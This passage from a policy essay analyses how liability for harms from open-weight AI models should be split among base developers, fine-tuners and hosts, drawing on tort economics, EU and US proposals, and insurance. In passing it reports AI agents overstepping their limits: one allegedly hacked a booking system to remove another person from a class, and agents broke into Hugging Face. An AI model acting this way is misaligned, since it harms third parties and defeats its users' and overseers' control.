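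Meta's announcement of Muse Spark Open is harder to assess. Meta says the model has strong safeguards and met the thresholds for release, but doesn't mention testing modified versions. It published a model card with detailed results and promised a full evaluation report "soon". If outsiders find a mistake when they read that report, it will be too late to recall the weights.

Nobody else had clearly promised to check for one either. People can download Muse Spark Open through services run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and seven other companies offered hosted access on the first day. The three cloud companies have frameworks, but they wrote them for models they develop themselves. Amazon, for example, promises to keep its own frontier models from exposing dangerous abilities without adequate safeguards. It could also assess Meta's model, but its framework doesn't require it to. The three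 companies have enough staff and computing power to test the few most capable open models before listing them, when a second opinion could still affect how widely a model spreads.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI turns some of these promises into commitments to a regulator. Independent experts drafted it, and the European Commission published it in July 2025 as a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed it. Meta refused, but it still has to meet the Act's requirements another way.

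For models with systemic risk, signatories to the code commit to safeguards robust enough to withstand adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks. They must also tell downstream modifiers and users how to report serious incidents. Under the transparency chapter, providers commit to giving firms that build on their models the information they need, normally within 14 days of a request. If A had signed, D could have asked about the model's limits before offering B's version. But A might have accurately described its own model's refusals without telling D how B had changed them.

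The code has the same gap as the frameworks. A company signs as the provider of its own models, so Amazon's signature does not commit it to testing Meta's models. The Commission would have to rely on Meta's duties as the provider, or on the general law for hosts.

Licences can also restrict who in the EU may use a model. Under the Llama 4 policy, companies based in the EU and people who live there are not licensed to use the multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. This does not apply to people who only use a product built on those models. A developer can have good commercial reasons for excluding EU users, but under the Commission's guidelines the restriction may also move a provider's duties to the firm that brings the model into Europe.

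### The Partnership on AI's map of roles

The Partnership on AI's guidance is broader than any single company's framework. It assigns 15 precautions to model providers, adapters (its word for fine-tuners), hosting services and application developers, and names the main and supporting parties for each.

| Role | Main party for | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | 12 of the 15 | Filtering data, testing, staged release |
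| Adapter | 1 | Safety measures for a particular use |
| Hosting service | 5 | Moderating uploads, enforcing its rules |
| Application developer | 6 | Monitoring use, reporting incidents |

The numbers add up to more than 15 because some precautions have several main parties. They don't measure effort, since filtering a huge dataset is far harder than setting up an address for complaints. But they show how little the workshop expected from fine-tuners. B would be the main party only for precautions suited to its use, and could concentrate on whether the model writes good code. Partnership on AI gives adapters a supporting role in safety evaluations and suggests that they *could* try to preserve the original safeguards. Testing whether the safeguards survived should be a main responsibility of any fine-tuner that publishes its version.

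The guidance is better on hosts. It separates sites that only offer downloads from services that run models, which it says should monitor use directly. Yet it lists hosting services as a supporting party for monitoring, behind model providers and application developers. That supporting role makes sense for C, but D should be a main party.

The Partnership also recommends different responses to recklessness and deliberate misuse. Better documentation and product rules can help people like B who make uninformed changes, but are unlikely to stop someone who removes safeguards on purpose. For deliberate misuse, it also suggests investing in public protections, such as security at biological laboratories. This usefully adds to the three tests, because society may need precautions that no firm in the supply chain can take.

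### What the laboratories asked legislators for

The clearest request for protection from lawsuits came in April 2026, when OpenAI supported SB 3444 in Illinois. The bill would have shielded frontier developers from liability for disasters such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, if they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic opposed it. The bill would not have affected the dental clinic, whose loss was far too small, but victims of a much larger attack could have lost their negligence claims, because a developer that tested its model carelessly but not recklessly could still have been protected. Illinois did pass SB 315, which leaves ordinary lawsuits available.

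The laboratories' known requests to Congress in the autumn were mainly about regulatory duties. In September, OpenAI asked for mandatory national rules, including test procedures, independent assessments, incident reports and evaluations that a model must pass before deployment (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). These rules would give OpenAI more duties but would not settle who pays when something goes wrong.

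Anthropic privately circulated its own draft bill. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) reports that the bill would let the government block the release of a model that imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) relays details from Politico, which obtained the draft. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's controls. Outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any such danger within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. Laboratories could pay the evaluators if the payment did not depend on the results.

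The draft would also override some state AI laws. The reported provisions don't include immunity from lawsuits, but the override could still weaken some claims, because a victim can often use a breach of a safety law as evidence of carelessness, and a law that Congress has overridden is much less useful for this. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed the draft and called its contents "sensible policies" that the company had been advocating since June. But the high threshold for blocking a release drew criticism, and *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) describes the company as on the defensive. The requirement that a danger be *imminent* would be a particular problem for open weights, because a model might become dangerous only after months of fine-tuning by other people, when it is too late to block its release.

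The White House proposed something closer to what A would want. In March 2026 it recommended that Congress bar states from penalising AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models. If Congress adopted this and courts treated damages as a penalty, A could escape the clinic's claim because the subscriber committed a crime, even if A had published the model without testing it.

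Some legislators want to hold AI developers more accountable. The Great American AI Act would suspend state laws on AI development for three years. Labour unions and consumer groups opposed it, and House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that negotiators in the Senate talks on a duty of care considered letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. A House Democrat went further with draft legislation to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers for damages, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

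## Which test gives the strongest incentive for safety?

People who want AI developers to be liable for more of the harm their models cause generally expect liability to make developers more careful. Whether it does depends on who else could prevent the harm, what prevention would cost them and whether they could pay for the harm afterwards. Economists worked out much of the theory decades ago, with cars, factories and guns in mind.

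In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. A court should therefore put the loss on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented the accident most cheaply, even if that party did nothing wrong. Justice Traynor had reasoned similarly in the exploding bottle case, where he wanted responsibility to lie "wherever it will most effectively reduce the hazards to life and health" (quoted in Schachtman Law's *Tort Law's Sleight of Hand*).

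Calabresi's idea is close to a control test that takes cost into account, but it looks for one party when often several could help prevent the harm. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analyses accidents that two parties can help prevent in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*. If a driver always has to compensate a cyclist in full, the cyclist has less financial reason to take care. If the driver pays only when careless, both have a reason to take care, the driver to avoid paying and the cyclist because nobody will cover the loss. The same reasoning applies to two firms that could both prevent harm to a stranger. A rule that lets each firm avoid liability by being careful can give both a full incentive to take care, whereas a rule that splits the loss gives each only a partial incentive.

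All this assumes the firms can pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, shows that someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000. Such people take too little care and take up dangerous activities they would avoid if they had to bear the whole loss.

Hay and Spier (2005), in *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, looked for a rule for products like guns, whose owners often can't pay for the harm they do. If the owners can pay, Hay and Spier would hold only them liable, because owners would then be careful and pay extra for safer guns. If the owners can't pay in full, under the best rule of strict liability in their basic model, the owner pays what they can and the manufacturer pays the rest. Owners are still too careless, but manufacturers have the right incentive to design safer guns, and the gun's price reflects the harm.

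### A's precaution and B's precaution

Suppose A publishes a model, and B, now a small company, fine-tunes it and offers the result to the public. There is a 10% chance that somebody uses B's version to do $1 billion of harm. A could spend $20 million on better safeguards before release, which would cut this risk by 5 percentage points. B could spend $5 million on checking and repairing its own version, which would cut it by 2 points. If both acted, the risk would fall to 3%. A's precaution would prevent an expected $50 million of harm and B's would prevent $20 million. Both are worth taking, and together they would save $45 million more than they cost.

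B has only $10 million. If B alone is liable, its precaution saves it 2% of $10 million, or $200,000, so B won't spend $5 million on it. A owes nothing, so it doesn't act either.

If A must pay whatever B can't, A stands to lose $990 million and takes its precaution because doing so saves it $49.5 million. B still takes no precaution because it has only $10 million to lose.

Under a benefit test, A might pay a fraction $s$ of the loss, according to its share of the profits. In millions of dollars, A's precaution then saves it $50s$ and costs 20, so A acts only if

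$$50s > 20, \quad \text{that is, } s > 0.4.$$

In the clinic's case, A received 5% of D's income. If A paid 5% of the damages here, its precaution would save it $2.5 million, which is too little for A to take it.

Suppose instead that B is rich enough to pay the whole $1 billion. The table shows who acts under each of five rules and the net saving to society, assuming A and B don't pay each other to take precautions.

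| Who pays for the harm | B has $10 million | B can pay in full |
|---|---|---|
| B alone | Nobody acts, $0 | B acts, $15 million |
| B first, A for the rest | A acts, $30 million | B acts, $15 million |
| A 5%, B 95% | Nobody acts, $0 | B acts, $15 million |
| A half, B half | A acts, $30 million | Both act, $45 million |
| Any careless firm, for the whole loss | A acts, $30 million | Both act, $45 million |

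Under the second rule, society does worse when B is rich, because A knows that B will pay for everything and so drops the more valuable precaution. Hay and Spier's model avoids this because buyers can see how safe each product is, so a rich B would pay A up to $50 million for a precaution that costs A $20 million. Two companies with a contract might agree on this, but B can't easily see how long the refusals in A's model will survive fine-tuning. If thousands of companies use the same published weights, each would also prefer that another one paid.

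If B is rich, both firms act when A's share of the loss is between 40% and 75%, so an equal split works with these numbers. But no court would know that range in advance. Under the last rule, a court doesn't need to know it and only has to decide whether each firm skipped a precaution that cost less than the harm it would have prevented, though that can be difficult.

A negligence rule can also motivate firms that are too poor for strict liability to affect. Under strict liability, B's precaution saves it an expected 2% of its assets, so B needs more than $250 million before it will spend $5 million. Under a negligence rule, B pays nothing if it is careful. If A has already taken its precaution and B is careless, B faces a 5% chance of losing everything it has, so assets of $100 million are enough to make it take the precaution. Shavell makes the same point, that negligence gives sharper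 incentives. This result depends on courts charging careless firms for the whole loss. If B could show that most such accidents would have happened anyway, and paid only for the extra risk, the threshold would return to $250 million.

Some fine-tuners have money but upload models anonymously. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, separate this "disappearing defendant" problem from inability to pay. If a rich B had only a 10% chance of being caught, taking the precaution would save it an expected $2 million instead of $20 million, so it wouldn't take it. Multiplying damages by ten for those who are caught would restore the incentive for a very rich B, but wouldn't change the incentive for a B with $10 million.

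### What happens when the firms bargain

The example leaves out any deal between the firms. *Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) models a developer and a fine-tuner who first agree how to share the revenue. The developer then improves the model's performance, and the fine-tuner improves it further. Each pays for its own work, which becomes more expensive the more it does, and each knows the other's costs.

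Even a firm that can dictate the terms often shares some revenue. If improvements cost the fine-tuner half as much as they cost the developer, the developer earns the most by keeping two thirds of the revenue and leaving the fine-tuner a third, because the fine-tuner's work increases the total. When several fine-tuners can use the AI model, some improve it, some sell it as it is and some stay out. The economic model includes neither harm nor liability, so it has no direct implications for safety.

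Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, add safety and a regulator that can set a minimum level for either firm. In the simplest version, safety is the only quality that counts and customers pay for it. The developer raises safety to $x$ at a cost of $x^2$, and the fine-tuner raises it from $x$ to $y$ at a cost of $(y-x)^2$. If the developer's share of the revenue is $s$ and each unit of safety earns one unit of revenue, the profits are

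$$U_{\text{developer}} = sy - x^2, \qquad U_{\text{fine-tuner}} = (1-s)y - (y-x)^2.$$

Suppose the developer and the fine-tuner split the revenue equally. Without regulation, each adds 0.25 to safety, so the final level is 0.5, and each makes a profit of 0.1875. Now the regulator requires the fine-tuner alone to reach 0.4, which is below the current level. The developer can stop investing in safety, since the fine-tuner will do all the work to stay in business. Safety falls to 0.4 and the developer's profit rises to 0.2. Any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 has a similar effect. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this form, there is always some weak minimum that lowers safety if both firms receive part of the revenue.

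Regulating both firms can help them as well as their customers. If the regulator requires 0.5 from the developer and 1 from the fine-tuner, safety doubles and each firm's profit rises to 0.25. They couldn't reach this result by promising to invest more, because each pays the full cost of its own work and gets only half the extra revenue. Once the developer had invested, the fine-tuner would gain by doing less than it promised, which regulation prevents.

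Laufer and colleagues also calculated examples in which both performance and safety matter. In one example with three fine-tuners, setting a minimum safety level for the fine-tuners alone made two of the three products less safe, while setting minimums for everyone avoided this.

The model fits a laboratory and its paying customers better than it fits A and B. It assumes that the firms negotiate, that the regulator can measure safety and that safer products earn more. It leaves out harm to strangers, which is the main reason for regulating frontier models. It also lets the fine-tuner add safety but never remove it, so B's accident with the refusals couldn't happen. The model is still a useful warning about laws that impose modest duties only downstream, because under such laws the developer may leave safety to somebody less able to provide it.

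Williams and colleagues worry that putting every duty on the developer could lead developers to restrict modifications too much. It could also leave regulators unable to step in directly when a developer's precautions fail.

### Comparing the three tests

The table compares the tests as incentives, assuming that courts apply them without a backstop or any other addition.

| | Control | Causation | Benefit |
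|---|---|---|---|
| Care before release | Strong if the test covers the decision to publish | Strong unless a later act breaks the chain | Weak if the developer's share is small, absent if it earns nothing |
| Care downstream | Strong for hosts, and for fine-tuners who can pay | Strong for fine-tuners who can pay, less certain for hosts | Strong only for firms with a large share of the income |
| Giving up control or splitting firms | Rewards both if the test ignores powers a firm could have kept | Does not reward giving up control, but a split can still protect assets | Rewards moving the profits to another company |
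| Open publication | Makes careless publication expensive | Can make every publication expensive | Favours free weights over paid access |
| Ease of proof | Fairly easy with contracts and records of decisions | Often needs experiments on the weights | Easy for total income, hard for income from the harm |

The control test gives A an incentive to take its precaution before release only if the court looks at what A controlled at that stage. A causation test also gives A an incentive to act, but A may reasonably hope that a court will blame B or the criminal instead. That hope weakens the incentive even if it turns out to be wrong, because A decides how much to spend on safety before it knows how the court will rule.

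A company can weaken the incentive under all three tests by splitting itself into separate firms. Suppose A sets up a subsidiary with $10 million to publish the weights. If only the subsidiary is liable, A's $20 million precaution saves the subsidiary just $500,000, so A is now in the same position as a poor defendant like B. Shavell recommends extending liability to other parties, including parent companies, if they have assets at stake and can control what the injurer does. A control test can do this fairly naturally, because the parent decided what the subsidiary would publish. A benefit test would also make the parent liable, but perhaps only for its share of the profits.

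Control should also be the easiest of the three to prove. A company usually records who approved a release, which test results they saw and what powers its contracts gave it. These records don't show whether better tests would have prevented the harm, so the victim still needs some evidence of causation. But a court can consider whether testing a fine-tuned copy was worth the cost without retraining the original model, whereas dividing the harm exactly among the parties might require retraining it.

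### The argument for strict liability

The tests determine which firms could be responsible, but not whether a responsible firm must pay even if it was careful. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) calls this a core dispute. It gives the example of an Australian who asked an AI agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else from the class. Even under strict liability, a court would have to choose among the model's maker, the cloud provider, the company that customised the agent and the user.

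In theory, strict liability has two advantages over negligence. First, a developer that pays for every accident has a reason to look for new precautions, whereas courts deciding negligence can usually judge only precautions that somebody has already thought of. Second, the developer has a reason to consider whether to publish at all. Under negligence, a careful developer owes nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it may release too many dangerous models.

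American law already imposes strict liability for activities that remain very dangerous even when people are careful, such as blasting. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) argues that courts should treat advanced AI the same way, because nobody can completely remove its risk to digital infrastructure. It discusses the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a case that suits strict liability well because no stranger had altered the model. Strict liability is harder to apply to a published model, which strangers can alter. A defendant would also point out that the traditional rule excludes activities in common use. A court might answer that very few companies train frontier models, although many people use chatbots.

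The law professor Gabriel Weil has made the most detailed case. In a 2024 paper, he proposed strict liability for developing advanced AI, compulsory insurance and a new use of punitive damages (damages beyond the victim's loss). His *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026) calls for three changes so that AI companies answer for what their systems do and for catastrophic risks. The report *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) would apply strict liability to only some AI harms and might ease the rules for technologies shown to be safer, such as future self-driving cars.

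Some people who share Weil's concern about catastrophes disagree with the remedy. *Some underrated reasons why the AI safety community should reconsider its embrace of strict liability* recommends that researchers work on turning good safety ideas into legal duties. Courts could then also find negligence more easily, because they would have a clear standard to judge developers against. For small fine-tuners, I think setting these duties is more urgent than imposing strict liability, because they need to know what to test and won't learn that from the threat of damages they can't pay.

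### The objections of 2026

By October 2026 strict liability was gaining support. Kahn (2026) objected in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea* that it might not work, could curtail open-source AI, and might push AI companies into their customers' markets.

The objection about open release is strong. Suppose A takes its $20 million precaution and B does nothing. With strict liability as the backstop, A still expects to pay $49.5 million, so publishing costs it $69.5 million in all, close to the $70 million it costs society. But if the published model is worth $200 million to the public and only $30 million to A, A will keep the weights private, and the public will lose far more than it saves. Ramakrishnan's article on foundation models in the *Yale Journal on Regulation* discusses such "externalized benefits" in connection with liability for misuse. Under negligence, a careful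 A would pay only for its $20 million precaution, so it would publish. But it would also publish a model worth only $40 million to everyone together, including $30 million to A, despite the $70 million cost to society.

Hay and Spier show how a backstop can also harm a market where most customers are harmless. In their example, a product costs $10 to make. Harmless buyers make up 99% of the market and value the product at $12.99. The other 1% value it at $310.01, and each does $300 of harm. The harm averages $3 per buyer, so a manufacturer liable for it must charge everyone $13. The harmless buyers then leave, and the price rises to $310 for the dangerous ones who remain. A host could avoid some of this by identifying risky customers and charging them more or turning them away, but a developer that gives its weights to everybody can't, so it may stop publishing them.

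Kahn's worry about customers' markets follows from the same incentives. If A must pay for B's mistakes, it may prefer to buy B, or to build a competing product and stop supplying B. The combined company would have the money to pay and could take both precautions, so safety might well improve. But customers would have fewer companies to choose from, and a mistake by the largest could affect everybody. A regulator could reduce the pressure by letting A rely on an independent test of B's version, so A could trust it without owning B.

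Strict liability deters catastrophes less well than smaller harms, because a company can't pay more than it has. A company that can pay at most $100 billion has no financial reason to care whether a disaster would cost $200 billion or $10 trillion. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* makes this point and proposes punitive damages when an AI system does limited harm in a way that could easily have been catastrophic. The company would then have to pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happened, while it could still afford the damages.

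The size of the penalty is hard to set. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $H$, the company can pay $w$, and courts expect $n$ smaller incidents with the same cause for every catastrophe. To charge the company for the part it could never pay, each smaller incident must cost an extra

$$P = \frac{H-w}{n}.$$

If $H$ is $10 trillion and $w$ is $100 billion, the penalty is $9.9 billion when $n$ is 1,000 and $99 billion, nearly everything the company has, when $n$ is 100. Nobody knows $n$ for a frontier model. A company could also reduce its penalties by preventing the small incidents while leaving the larger danger in place, and if a disaster came without any warning, the company would have paid no penalties beforehand.

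### Can insurance fill the gap?

Compulsory insurance makes a company pay something, through its premiums, for losses larger than its assets. Few companies that could cause such losses would buy enough insurance voluntarily. Shavell notes that if someone with $30,000 insures against a $100,000 loss, seven tenths of the premium covers money that the person would never have had to pay.

Suppose the law requires B to insure the whole $1 billion, and A has already taken its precaution. A fair premium is $50 million if B is careless and $30 million if B is careful. If the insurer could check whether B was careful, B would spend $5 million on care to save $20 million in premiums. But B has only $10 million and can't afford either premium, so in effect the law forbids B to publish. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such requirements may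 undesirably keep people with few assets out of an activity. He adds that compulsory insurance weakens incentives if insurers can't observe how careful their customers are, because everyone then pays the same premium.

Insurers don't yet know enough about AI to do this well. *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (Tufts Now, 2026) explains that past losses are a poor guide to a technology that changes so quickly, and suggests that disclosure rules would help insurers price more of the risk. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes government measures to build a market for AI insurance. *Tiger King vs. AI Tiger King* (Solove, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors, in its filing for a stock market listing, that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

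A mutual insurer, which its customers own, might do better. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes one for the frontier companies. With their own money at stake, the companies would enforce common standards, review one another's incidents and share the cost of safety research. They also understand the technology much better than an ordinary insurer does. But they might agree on standards that suit them all, so a regulator should have a say. Even their combined money wouldn't cover the largest disasters.

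### Liability for each decision, with a backstop

The example suggests combining two rules. Each firm would be liable for careless decisions that it controlled, and the base developer would pay any damages that a careless fine-tuner or host couldn't. Both firms then take their precautions if B can pay for the harm. If B can't, A takes its own precaution and also gains from making B's easier.

Under the backstop, A would save $19.8 million if B acted. It could use some of that money to publish an automatic test for missing refusals, with a tool for restoring them. If this reduced the cost of B's precaution from $5 million to $100,000, B would act, because it would save $200,000. Both rules are needed, because A has no reason to build the tool without the backstop and B has no reason to use it without some liability. B must also know that the danger exists, so A should put the test where people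 download the weights.

The backstop needs limits. If B trains the model on a collection of real attacks, making A pay may discourage publication without making the model any safer. A could therefore avoid liability by proving that B added the dangerous ability and that reasonable tests before release would not have revealed the risk. A should have to prove this because it has the records and can afford the experiments. This brings back some of the difficulty of the causation test, but only when A uses this defence.

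The backstop should also apply to those who decide to publish the model. If a company helps to plan a model and lets a university release it, a backstop on the university alone would be worthless. For the same reason, parent companies should backstop their subsidiaries. But liability has to stop somewhere. Hay and Spier ask whether the sellers of the fertiliser and the fuel, and the company that rented out the truck, should all have paid for the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995. For AI, it makes more sense to stop at the firms that decided how to train, test and release the model than to include everyone who sold them chips or electricity.

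Open publication would probably suffer under the backstop, which is a good reason to confine the backstop to the most capable models. A cap on liability would also help. Under a similar arrangement for American nuclear operators, every operator contributes to a common fund if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, and the law limits the total. But a cap on A's liability also limits its incentive to take precautions. With a cap of $400 million, the precaution would save A $20 million, exactly what it costs, and with any lower cap A would have no financial reason to take it.

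When the harm could exceed what the developer can pay, somebody has to require the precautions directly. Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, supports liability but objects to using it as an argument against regulation. Shavell also sees a use for regulation when injurers can't pay, though its value depends on how well the regulator knows which precautions work. He adds that fear of prison may influence people who have no money to lose. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that several US senators want both criminal and civil liability for makers and users of advanced models. Criminal penalties would suit someone who deliberately sells a model for attacks, but they would be harsh for two hobbyists who didn't test whether their model refuses harmful requests.
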